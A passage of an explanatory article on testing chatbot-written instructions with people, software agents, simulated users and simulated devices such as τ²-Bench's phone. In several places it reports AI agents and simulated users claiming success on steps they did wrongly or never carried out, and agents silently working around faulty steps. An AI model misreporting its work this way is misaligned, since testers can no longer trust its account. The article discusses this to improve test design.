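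A company can instead test a template with fixed wording and a few blanks. For a router, the blanks might be the time to hold the button, what the lights do and the name of the Wi-Fi page. People try the template on several routers, and software checks the values filled in against the manufacturers' data. The model then only has to choose the right template, which is much easier to test than free text. But the model can't help with a router that has no template, and it will be worse at adapting the steps to someone's unusual problem.

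Monitoring real use covers the answers people get. The chatbot can ask a day later whether the phone is online, and the company can count replies such as "there is no Security Centre". But many people who give up will never reply, and the woman who changed the wrong password would report success. The company also discovers a harmful answer only after someone has followed it.

The right choice depends on how much harm a bad answer could do. For silencing a phone at night, testing a sample of answers and doing some monitoring is probably enough, because most mistakes are easy to undo. For changing a wound dressing, it would be safer to let the model choose and explain tested steps but not rewrite them. In either case, the company should keep a fixed set of questions and ask them again before releasing a new model. If a new answer would change what the follower does, people should try following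 it.

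## Having software agents follow the instructions

A company that retests its chatbot's answers before every release can't recruit 40 people each time. If the instructions are for a computer, a software agent can follow them instead. It can repeat the same test every night, and if it works on a disposable copy of the system, a failed attempt does no harm. An agent can do steps 6 to 10 of the router instructions, which take place in a browser, but it can't push a paper clip into the router.

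### From a clean machine to a saved record

A typical test goes like this:

1. A program creates a *container*, an isolated software environment that holds only what the tester has chosen. It deletes the container after the attempt, so every attempt has the same start state.
2. The agent gets the goal and the instructions, but no other documentation.
3. The agent carries out the steps in order, by typing commands or clicking.
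4. After each step, the agent or a separate program checks that the step had the intended effect.
5. The system saves the commands, their output and screenshots, because the container will be gone when someone wants to know what went wrong.
6. A separate outcome check examines the final state.

Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, worked out the fourth stage in detail. They had agents carry out written test cases for websites. One test case was to open a university's home page, click "European University" and then "ALL NEWS", and check for links that mention a project called ARTEMIS. Before each click, the system checks that the page has the right link or button. Afterwards, it checks that the page has changed and that the agent has completed the action. If any of these checks fails, the verdict is "inconclusive", because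 the test did not get far enough to judge the website.

Salva and Taguelmimt were testing websites and assumed the steps were correct. When the steps themselves are being tested, a missing button counts as a result. Step 8 of the router instructions would fail immediately, because the page has no link called Security Centre.

A step can also go wrong unnoticed. If the agent clicks the wrong link and reports success, every later check happens on the wrong page. In *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution*, Bardet, Zermache and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having a larger model perform each action from the same starting page. If the two models ended up on different pages, the system recorded an error, moved the agent to the larger model's page and continued. Without this correction, one small model's measured performance was off by 44%.

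The correction resembles a tester holding down the reset button so that a session can continue. But a larger model may also work around a badly written step. Comparing the agent's pages with pages a person saved during a correct attempt is a safer way to test instructions.

### The Drasi tutorials

A team of four Microsoft engineers supports Drasi, an open-source program that detects changes in data and triggers reactions to them. Its tutorials have users set up databases and a cluster of containers inside a ready-made environment from GitHub, a site for sharing code. In late 2025, GitHub updated that environment to require a newer version of Docker, the software that runs the containers, and every Drasi tutorial stopped working. The team tested the tutorials by hand, so it didn't immediately know the extent of the damage. Users were unlikely to report the problem, according to Microsoft's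 *How Drasi used GitHub Copilot to find documentation bugs* (April 2026), because most people who get stuck on a first tutorial move on.

The engineers give two reasons why tutorials break. First, the writers know too much. When they wrote "wait for the query to bootstrap", they knew to run a command that lists the queries and watch for the word "Running", but a newcomer wouldn't. Second, nothing flags outdated text. If someone renames a file, the code that uses it fails at once, but a tutorial can keep giving the old name until a user complains.

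The team therefore built an agent to play a new user. Its design has three rules:

- **Naive:** it should know only what the tutorial tells it.
- **Literal:** it should run every command exactly as written, and fail if a step is missing.
- **Unforgiving:** it should stop if the output differs from what the tutorial promises.

The agent runs in the same kind of container that real users get. It can type commands, open web pages and compare them with the tutorial's screenshots. Its prompt tells it to skip optional sections and not to start debugging. The container blocks outside connections. After each run, the system destroys the container but keeps the screenshots, the output of important commands and the agent's report. The report must contain a fixed pass or fail phrase, which an ordinary program searches for. Every week the system tries all six tutorials in parallel and files a bug report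 for any that fail.

In more than 200 sessions, the agent identified 18 distinct problems. Microsoft describes three of them and how the team fixed them:

- One tutorial told users to open a tunnel to a service and then run another command. The tunnel's command has to keep running, but the agent stopped it in order to type the next one. The team added a warning to open a new terminal for the steps that follow.
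- Another tutorial said "Verify the query is running", and the agent couldn't tell how. The team replaced the sentence with an exact command, `drasi wait -f query.yaml`.
- Drasi's output had gained new columns and lost old ones, but the screenshots still showed the 2024 version. The agent flagged every mismatch, and the team updated the examples.

The tunnel would probably have stopped many newcomers, but the old screenshots might not have. Microsoft points out that a human tester might have glossed over them. So the 18 problems weren't necessarily all critical. Microsoft also doesn't report how many false alarms the agent raised, or whether fewer newcomers got stuck after the fixes.

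### What a prompt and a retry can hide

Prompting a model to act as if it were new to Drasi can't remove what it has learned. Drasi's code and tutorials are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The models can also draw on far more information about Docker than many newcomers have. The prompt evidently had some effect, because the agent stopped when it could probably have guessed how to verify a query. But the results don't show how many other gaps the agent filled without comment, because a tutorial passes if the agent fills the gaps in it.

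The retry rule is a bigger problem. Because agents sometimes fail at clear steps, the system retries failed runs in up to three stages, starting with the model Gemini-Pro and moving to Claude Opus. If a badly worded step causes 40% of attempts to fail, and the attempts are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three will succeed (1 − 0.4³) and the tutorial will pass. Using a stronger model for later attempts makes a pass even more likely, but a newcomer who fails can't hand the tutorial to a more experienced colleague.

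Dropping retries would produce many false alarms, so it seems better to keep them but report the result of the first attempt separately. If first attempts keep failing at the same step, the text is probably at fault, even if the tutorial passes after retries every week.

### How reliably agents carry out written steps

How many retries a test needs depends on how often the agent itself makes mistakes. Salva and Taguelmimt tried eight fairly small models, running each test case 20 times. They required at least 93.32% accuracy, a threshold borrowed from industrial quality control, in judging whether a page was ready, carrying out the action and checking the result. Only Llama 3.1 70B met the threshold, scoring 98% or more on each task.

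That threshold is too low for long procedures, because an agent's errors add up over the steps just as a person's do. If the mistakes are independent, an agent at the threshold would correctly complete a ten-step procedure only half the time, even with perfect instructions. At 98% accuracy per step, almost one run in five would still fail.

Some of the inconsistency did come from the wording. One test case asked the agent to check that the term "Course" was present four times. Some models looked for exactly four and others for at least four, and the same model could change its reading between runs. This is useful to a tester, because a step that one agent reads in two ways may well confuse people too. But consistent behavior doesn't show that a step is clear, since the model Qwen 3 14B behaved very predictably even on test cases it got wrong.

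Instructions are harder to follow on live websites. In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o replay tutorials from the web in a browser to produce training data for other agents. On 400 tasks, it succeeded 52% of the time with the tutorial's steps and about 16% with only the goal. The paper reports this as a 23% improvement, but the difference is 36 percentage points. The steps don't account for all of that difference, because the tutorials also gave the starting page's address. The overall success rate for replaying tutorials was 39.9%.

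In one failed test, an agent followed a tutorial for booking a restaurant table in Boston for April 22, but the calendar already showed October 2024. The agent kept looking for a way back to April until it failed. A person would have noticed that the date had passed and picked another. The steps may have worked for any future date, so a tester should check why the agent failed before blaming the text.

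The success rates also depend on a lenient judge, GPT-4o, which decided whether each attempt had succeeded from the agent's actions and reasoning. It was prompted to accept attempts in which the agent did most things right but forgot to save, or completed only one of two subtasks. An agent that typed a new Wi-Fi password but never tapped Apply could pass. The judge was also told to accept any attempt with more than eight correct actions, which probably favours agents with a long list of steps to follow. These rules may be acceptable for collecting training data, but measuring a completion rate requires checking the final state.

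### Scoring a text by how much it helps an agent

Xu and colleagues' goal-only runs are a control arm. Several studies from 2026 use the same comparison to score written guides for agents. The largest, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran 87 tasks with and without expert-written agent skills, three times each, in 18 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with a *harness*, the program that connects it to files and tools. Fixed tests rather than an LLM judge checked the results.

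The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, agents had to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which specified the standard US method and the functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time.

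The average gain is probably higher than a typical skill would produce, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, agents did worse with a skill than without one on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills called for a more complicated method than the task needed, or replaced an approach that would have worked better.

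The two groups with shorter skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the group with the longest skills added only 0.7, though it had just five tasks. By contrast, the LLM judge that Chang and colleagues trained passed longer answers more often.

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, which fresh agents then used. Compared with having no skills, the pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like evidence that models write harmful instructions, but the researchers' audit of individual runs found several different problems:

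- Of the 12 runs audited for Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 never opened or mentioned the skills, so the text can't have affected the result.
- With Claude Code, the writing and the task shared a single attempt. On a task about converting a 3D model, writing the skill used up the attempt, although the writer had already produced a correct file along the way.
- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agents that followed it gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The expert's skill had warned against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, however, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.
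- In the clearest success, the writer had worked in the same environment as the test and listed the exact parts of the app to fix. The skill was close to an answer key.

The audit doesn't fully explain the drop, because a skill that the agent never opens should leave the pass rate unchanged. It does show that, before interpreting a score, testers should confirm the agent read the skill.

Using the same follower for every text makes the comparison cleaner. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SkillGenBench, compared five methods of generating skills, each with six models. The same agent then tried to use the skills from every method and model. Without any skills, it solved 13.8% of the code-based tasks and 23.4% of the document-based ones, with up to three tries at each. Averaged over the six models, only one method beat both figures,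 and only slightly, with 14.4% and 25.0%.

### Guides that repeat what the agent can already find

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project is organised, which tools to use and how to test changes. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 programming tasks with and without such files. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other. Files written by the projects' developers, which were available for 138 of the tasks, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets.

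The files affected what the agents did. The agents used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted all the other documentation and repeated the test with three of the agents. This time the model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. So the model-written files were somewhat useful, but they had mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. A tester who leaves the official manual in the container could wrongly conclude that a chatbot's instructions are useless.

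In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no effect on correctness across 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. In attempts that nearly passed, Khatri found that the agents had mostly lacked skill, not information. For example, one agent built the right improvement to a program but left in a bug that no description of the project would have prevented.

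A pass rate can also miss a benefit. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it is a reason to record time and steps as well as success.

### When the agent succeeds despite the text

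A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, but it is better at completing the task without good instructions, because it may already know the product or explore until it finds what it needs. At step 8 of the router instructions, such an agent would find no Security Centre, look through the other menus and change the password on the Wireless page. The outcome check would pass, even though the same step can lead a person to change the wrong password.

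Many agents are built to fix setup problems as they go. Repo2Run, described in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), prepares software projects for testing. Its agent can install packages and edit code, and the setup counts as complete once the tests can run, even if they fail. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that is given a research paper, its code and its README, the file that usually explains how to set up the code. When a command fails, the agent diagnoses the error and tries something else. This helps a reviewer who wants to run the code, but it is a poor test of the README because the agent may have succeeded without it.

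The simplest way to check whether the instructions helped is to also run the agent with only the goal. If it gets the phone online in 18 of 20 attempts with the instructions and in 17 of 20 without them, the 90% completion rate provides almost no evidence about the instructions. Zhou and colleagues used a similar check when choosing tasks for SkillGenBench. They sent a task back for revision if a strong model could pass it at least 20% of the time without the source documents.

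If the agent does too well without the text, the tester can switch to a weaker agent, which will know less and improvise less but also make more mistakes of its own. To check that an agent is suitable, the tester can give it instructions that people have followed successfully, and then the same instructions without an essential step. The agent should nearly always succeed with the complete version and nearly always fail with the incomplete one. The tester has to repeat this check for each agent. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both agents, six were borderline (some passes and some failures) for one agent but not the other.

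Planting more faults gives an estimate of how many the agent misses. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025), which studies errors in READMEs, has a sensible rule for choosing them. An error counts only if it prevents a step from succeeding and correcting it lets the setup work. The paper uses a language model to judge this, but a tester can check by running the instructions with and without the error. If the agent reports only 12 of 20 planted faults, a clean report on a new text is only weak evidence that the text has no faults. Some of the texts should have no planted faults, so that the tester can also count false alarms.

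Another remedy is to forbid repairs. The Drasi team did this in the prompt, but it is more reliable to prevent them. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, a model turns each README into a script and is told to match the text exactly, even if the script will fail. A computer then runs the script exactly as written. This works for typed commands but not for menus, where something has to find the right button on the screen. It can also be too strict, because a script will stop at a small typo that most people would notice and correct.

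The tester can instead let the agent make repairs and count them, by comparing the saved record with the text and marking each action as one the text asked for, one it left out, or one that contradicts it. If the agent finds the Wireless page by itself, it has departed from the text at step 8, so the writer needs to change that step. The tester can then report, for example, that 18 of 20 attempts reached the goal but only 3 did so without a departure. The count should come from the record rather than the agent's own account, because some of the agents that Salva and Taguelmimt tested reported success on steps they had done wrongly. Counting departures is probably the most useful of all these remedies, because it works with any agent and produces a list of things to fix. But somebody has to decide what counts as a departure, which probably should include opening three wrong menus first but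 not scrolling down to find a button.

Even a strictly literal agent doesn't read the way people do. Like an expert reviewer, it normally sees the whole text before it starts, so it knows about a warning even if the warning comes after the step it applies to. The tester can fix this by revealing one step at a time, but the agent still won't skip a paragraph because it looks boring or start before reading anything, as a person might.

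## Testing device instructions on a simulated device with a simulated user

Because a software agent can't press buttons on a real router, a tester can give it a simulated one whose reset button is a function the agent calls. The tester can instantly restore the simulated device to its starting state and read its final state directly. If a language model also plays the device's owner, the test can include the questions and corrections that a fixed text leaves out. A widely used example is the simulated phone in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. One attempt cost about 15 cents when the benchmark came out in June 2025.

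### A phone that only the customer can operate

In the benchmark's phone tasks, an AI agent works for a phone company and talks to a customer whose phone has a fault. The agent can view and change the customer's account, for instance by enabling roaming on the line, but only the customer, played by a second language model, can operate the phone. So the agent has to ask questions to find out what is wrong, then explain what to do.

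The simulated phone is a small database that records details such as whether airplane mode is on, whether the SIM card is in place and how strong the signal is. The simulated user has 30 functions for operating it. Half read the phone's state, such as the network status, and half change it, for example by switching airplane mode on or off. Each function returns a short message like one a person might see on the screen. The simulated user is prompted to call a function only when the agent asks for it, to do one thing at a time, and never to make up a result.

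Barres and colleagues define each fault as three sets of functions:

t = (F_init, F_sol, F_assert)

F_init sets the start state by breaking the phone, F_sol contains the procedure for repairing it, and F_assert is the outcome check, which tests whether the repair worked. A program combines the faults into 2,285 tasks and tests each one before any agent attempts it. The outcome check must fail until the repair is complete and then pass. Testing the check only on the start state would miss cases where it passes after a partial repair. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks, each with two to nine faults. Scoring depends only on the final state, so any repair that works will pass.

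### One phone from fault to final check

In one published task, the phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. The customer, John Smith, knows only that his phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. The model playing him has instructions to follow the agent's guidance, show mild frustration if the first attempt fails, and treat the problem as solved when the status bar shows a signal. The table shows how the phone's state changes during the conversation.

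| Event | Function | Airplane mode | SIM card | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program sets the faults | `turn_airplane_mode_on`, `unseat_sim_card` | On | Loose | None |
| The agent asks about airplane mode and signal bars, and Smith looks | `get_network_status` | On | Loose | None |
| The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off | `toggle_airplane_mode` | Off | Loose | None |
| The agent asks about the SIM card, and the phone reports it as invalid | `get_sim_status` | Off | Loose | None |
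| The agent asks him to take the card out and put it back | `reseat_sim_card` | Off | In place | Excellent |
| A program checks that the phone is connected | `assert_service_status` | Off | In place | Passes |

When Smith first looks, the phone shows both faults, but he mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal, which is what the agent asked about. The agent then has to notice that one repair wasn't enough. Smith also departs slightly from his script by showing no frustration when the first repair fails and just asking what to try next. This doesn't affect the result, because the final check depends only on the phone's state, not on the conversation. If Smith had thanked the agent and left while the phone was still offline, the attempt would have failed.

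### What one function call leaves out

For the first repair, the agent told Smith to turn airplane mode off. It didn't explain where the setting was, and it didn't need to, because he could change it with one function call. A real person has to find the setting. Reseating a SIM card also takes one function call on the simulated phone, but a real person has to find the tray, push a pin into the right hole and put the card back the right way round.

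The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the agent asks for the right actions in a workable order. It can catch a missing step, because the phone stays broken, but it probably can't catch a menu that doesn't exist. If an agent told Smith to turn off airplane mode in a made-up Security Centre menu, the model playing him would probably call the same function and report success.

A tester could build a more detailed device. For the quiet-hours steps, the simulated user could have only two functions, one to open a menu by name and one to tap an item, with all the names copied from the real phone. If the instructions invented a menu, trying to open it would return an error. The setup would remove the daughter's number from the contacts, and the final check would simulate the three test calls.

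The router's reset function could take the number of seconds the button is held, and only restart the router if that number is under ten. But a language model that reads "press the button inside and let go" has to choose a number, and it may choose ten because it has learned how routers usually work. The test would then fail to show that the instructions leave out the time, as can happen with an over-competent agent. Each extra detail in the simulation takes time to build and can contain mistakes. For phones and computers, it may be simpler to have an agent operate the real software.

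### From 34% to 99%

When the benchmark came out, models did badly on the phone tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them in a single attempt, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 did much better on the benchmark's retail tasks (74%), in which the customer only talks. Success on the phone tasks also fell as repairs got longer, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

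By 2026 the leading models had almost perfect scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for GPT-5.4 and 98.7% for GPT-5.2. In November 2026, the top three models on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, scored 98.8% to 99.1%, and they included small models such as GLM-4.7-Flash. Each of the 114 tasks counts for about 0.9 points, so these models fail about one task per run and differ from each other by less than one task. The test can therefore still identify a weak model, but it no longer distinguishes between good ones.

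In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the phone tasks in its main index with a banking test from the same family, τ³-bench, to "better separate frontier models". It replaced the banking test too in September. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.5 solves only 37.4% of the banking tasks. This score is poor evidence of how well the model guides people, because the tasks mainly require an agent to find the right rules in 698 documents and apply them.

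Better models probably explain most of the rise from 49% to 99%, but the test has changed too. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to the phone tasks after outside audits, including one by Amazon. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a change to the simulated user's prompt to stop it from ending conversations too early. The change is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't lose points when the customer hangs up for no reason, but it makes the score harder to compare with those of models tested with the original prompt.

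The choice of simulated user can matter more than the choice of agent. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven different models as the customer. GPT-5.5's success rate on the phone tasks ranged from 83.3% to 96.5%. Each pairing had only one run per task, so chance could account for a few points of that range, but even half of it would be far more than the gap between the top models on the leaderboard.

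### Guiding someone through a repair

Barres and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a system to find out how much it matters. They removed the simulated user and gave the agent a written summary of the problem and all the functions, including those on the phone, so that it could make the repair itself. Success was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when they had to guide a user instead. So the models could make many repairs themselves that they couldn't get a user to make.

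Part of the drop may have causes other than poor explanations. The summary described the problem and what would count as fixing it, which the agent otherwise had to learn by asking. The simulated user also made errors that made success impossible in 6% of a hand-checked sample of conversations. If that rate held across all conversations, these errors could explain up to 6 of the 18 points.

In another version, the agent got the exact list of actions and only had to get the customer to do his part. Both models did better than in the normal test, especially o4-mini. This version is the closest to a test of instructions, because the procedure is known to be right and the agent has to guide someone through it. This test would suit a company that already has a correct manual and wants a chatbot to explain it.

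The losses of 18 and 25 points don't apply to current models. If an agent solves 99% of the tasks while guiding a customer, having to guide the customer lowers its score by at most one point. But the simulated customer usually understands an instruction the first time and carries it out with one function call, so the new scores don't show that the agent could guide a confused person equally well.

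Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, although an expert helping a novice has to work out how the novice thinks and adapt the explanation. They did give some simulated users a personality. The easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator who handles everyday phone features well. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, doesn't know what "VPN" means and worries that restarting the phone might delete precious photos.

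Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but with a user who had no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Each task came with only one of these three users, so some of the differences may reflect harder tasks. A more basic problem is that the librarian has the same 30 functions as the administrator, so a librarian who is anxious about taking out the SIM card can still reseat it perfectly with one function call.

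### How often simulated users break their own rules

To check the simulated user, two people separately reviewed each of 50 phone conversations. They looked for places where it broke its instructions, misused functions or replied unnaturally. They found errors in 8 conversations (16%), including 3 (6%) with a critical error that prevented the agent from completing the task. (A caption in the paper reports no critical errors, but the counts and the text both give three.) With a sample this small, the true rate of critical errors could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

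The rates were higher on the retail tasks, with errors in 40% of conversations and critical errors in 12%. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated phone, since a user who can look at a status bar has less need to invent an answer.

Even with the phone, simulated users sometimes claim to have done things that they haven't. Jain and Sandhu describe one who said, "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now", and then claimed to have waited a bit, but never called the function. Another reported that a picture message had gone through when the last check had shown a failure. Real people can do this too, so an agent should be able to cope with it. But a tester needs to know when it happens, or they might blame the instructions when the simulated user never carried out the step.

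Jain and Sandhu compared the functions that users called with those each repair required. In 54 of 658 phone conversations (8%), the user had missed at least one required action. An LLM judge that checked the same conversations against written criteria found no fault with the user in 23 of the 54. The judge may have overlooked the omission, or the agent may never have asked for the action, in which case the user was right not to do it. A tester can find out which happened by comparing, at each step, what the agent asked for, what the user claimed to do and what the phone recorded.

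The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early. One opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number before the agent had asked for either. Across the phone, retail, airline and banking tasks, the simulated user broke at least one of its rules in 24.4% of successful attempts. Early disclosure barely changed the success rate, but in successful attempts it reduced the agent's function calls by about one on average.

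The information a simulated user volunteers could matter more for device instructions. If the simulated user starts by giving the router's exact model and software version, the chatbot doesn't need to ask for them, which it might have failed to do. The people in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left out necessary information.

### How simulated users compare with people

A simulated user can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Two studies from 2026 tested this by having people play the user on tasks from the original τ-bench. In those tasks, which involve changing flights and returning purchases, the customer only talks.

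In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), published in January, GPT-4o was always the agent. Its success on 115 retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a swing of about 9 points. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had sorted these into six levels of difficulty, according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. They measured the mismatch with a weighted average:

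ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level. For participants in the United States, the average mismatch was 15.1 points. The overall success rates differed by much less. Simulated users averaged 50% across the six levels because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and people averaged 45.2%.

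On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Part of that gap is probably luck, because an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Luck is less likely to explain the gap on tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

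The agent also did worse with some groups of people. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A test with one kind of simulated user would have missed these differences. Tests of device instructions could easily miss similar ones, since people describe the same broken phone in very different words.

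Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover writing style, how much information the user gives at a time, requests for clarification and reactions to the agent's mistakes. ECE again measures the mismatch in success rates, here as a fraction. Eval measures how well the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other.

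About 7 points of the 17-point gap between DeepSeek and people come from writing style, such as politeness and length. Style probably matters little when someone is trying to turn off airplane mode. On success rates alone, some simulated users were close to people. GPT-4o's mismatch was 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people.

The differences that matter more for instructions are that simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. More capable models did not reliably imitate people better, so testers can't solve the problem just by using the newest model.

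These studies may understate the difference from ordinary use, because the people were also playing a role. They had a written description of what the customer wanted, and none of them had their own flight or refund at stake.

Neither study had people operate a device, so their evidence about hands-on instructions is indirect. Language models can ask for a refund, as people can, but they don't make physical mistakes such as hitting the wrong button with a large thumb or missing a setting because the text is small. The simulated phone makes a direct comparison fairly easy, since a researcher could give people real phones with airplane mode on and a loose SIM card, connect them to the same agents, and compare their completion rates with those of simulated users.

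### Planting faults in the simulated user

Without such a comparison, a tester might rely on a score meant to measure how realistic a simulated user is. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such scores in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately giving simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early, favouring one agent and approving broken work. They then checked whether the scores fell.

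Of the four earlier methods tested, three detected five or six of the ten faults, and the fourth, from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. None of the four detected when the user favoured one agent. One method almost always gave higher scores to groups in which every user approved broken work than to normal groups.

The researchers' method detected all ten faults, but they designed it after finding the gaps in the other methods, so it needs testing on faults that somebody else has chosen. One of its measures identified a group every time when all the users in it approved broken work, but when only half of them did, its measures of group behaviour did no better than chance.

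Judging realism by averages can be misleading. The normal simulated users kept conversations going longer than real people did, so cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic on some measures, even though they now left before the work was finished.

The method in this study carries over to devices, but the detection rates may not, because the sessions were about making web apps, games and documents. Before relying on a simulated phone user, a tester could tell it to skip one step in some conversations and claim to have done it, or to say that the phone works when it doesn't. The outcome check should catch a false report of success, and the phone's record should show the skipped step. If the test blames the instructions for these planted errors, the tester needs to fix the test before using it on new text.

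### Appliances that behave as their manuals describe

A phone's settings are already data, but an appliance also has doors, knobs and buttons. *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025) describes a system that reads a manual and builds a model of the appliance as a *state machine*:

M = ⟨S, A, T, S_g⟩

S is the set of states the appliance can be in, A is the set of actions, T determines how each action changes the state, and S_g is the set of states that count as reaching the goal. Some actions, such as pressing Menu, go straight to a particular state, while others, such as pressing the plus button, change a setting by one step.

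Testing instructions on a simulated device is useful for finding hidden assumptions about the device's starting state. Suppose a washing machine's temperature button steps through 20, 30, 40 and 60 degrees. "Press the button twice" gives 40 degrees if the machine starts at 20, but 60 if it starts at 30. A program can try the instruction from every starting temperature and find the ones where it fails. This test doesn't show whether people will find the button, or whether the real machine behaves like the model.

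Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the *CheckManual* benchmark from 3D models of household appliances. They had language models invent a function for each button and knob, and generated manuals to match. People checked the results for errors, such as an oven knob that goes up to 500°C. The benchmark has 1,107 manuals for 369 appliances and 1,464 tasks of up to 18 steps. Robots have to plan each task and, in some versions, carry it out in a simulator.

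The functions are invented, so a robot can't have learned them from the real product's manual and is less likely to succeed without good instructions. But the benchmark can't be used to check instructions for appliances people own, and a robot may fail because of its grip or vision rather than the instructions.

*RealAppliance* (Gao, Long and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 real appliances, including their springs, timers, safety locks and displays. On one simulated mixer, the motor head lifts only after someone releases the safety lock, so instructions that leave out this step should fail. The researchers programmed each appliance to behave as its manual describes, so a test can show whether instructions agree with the manual, but not whether the manual is right. If the manual gives a three-second hold for a button that needs five seconds on the real appliance, an instruction to hold it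 for three seconds will still pass.

Gao and colleagues also chose manuals with clear descriptions and left out appliances whose buttons were too small for a robot. These choices suit robotics research, but they exclude some of the products that people probably find hardest to use.

The benchmark has 979 tasks, and a plan written in advance passes only if every action and setting is exactly right, so some plans that would work may fail. Another part of the benchmark, more useful for testing instructions, changes something partway through a task, for example by opening a closed door, and the model must then give the next action. A person's mistake has much the same effect, so this part could test whether a chatbot can help someone recover from one. In the test that combines all the stages, the simulator performs each action automatically, without a hand or a robot arm, so it can't show that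 a lid is too stiff to open.

### Crochet patterns that a program can check

Some crafts already have a precise notation, so they don't need a simulated object. *CrochetBench* (2025) has models translate written crochet patterns into a formal language, which a program then tries to compile, or convert into a form it can run. The nine models tested, which all handle both images and text, were moderately good at recognising stitches and choosing the right instructions from a list, but struggled to write instructions with several steps or patterns that the program could run.

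A program that tracks the stitches in a crochet pattern could catch errors that a reader might miss by not doing the sums. Suppose the second round of a hat has 12 stitches, and the pattern for the third round says to make one stitch in the next stitch and two in the one after, and to do this seven times. Each repeat uses two stitches of the round below, so seven repeats need 14, and someone crocheting the hat would run out of stitches after the sixth. The correct number of repeats is six, which gives a third round of 18 stitches.

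The model translating the pattern might silently change seven repeats to six, or introduce a mistake into a correct pattern, so a tester should compare the translation with the original before trusting either a pass or a failure. Even a correct translation leaves out how tightly the person pulls the yarn, which affects the size of the hat, so a pattern with the right number of stitches in every round can still produce a hat that doesn't fit.

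## Having people follow machine-written directions in virtual worlds

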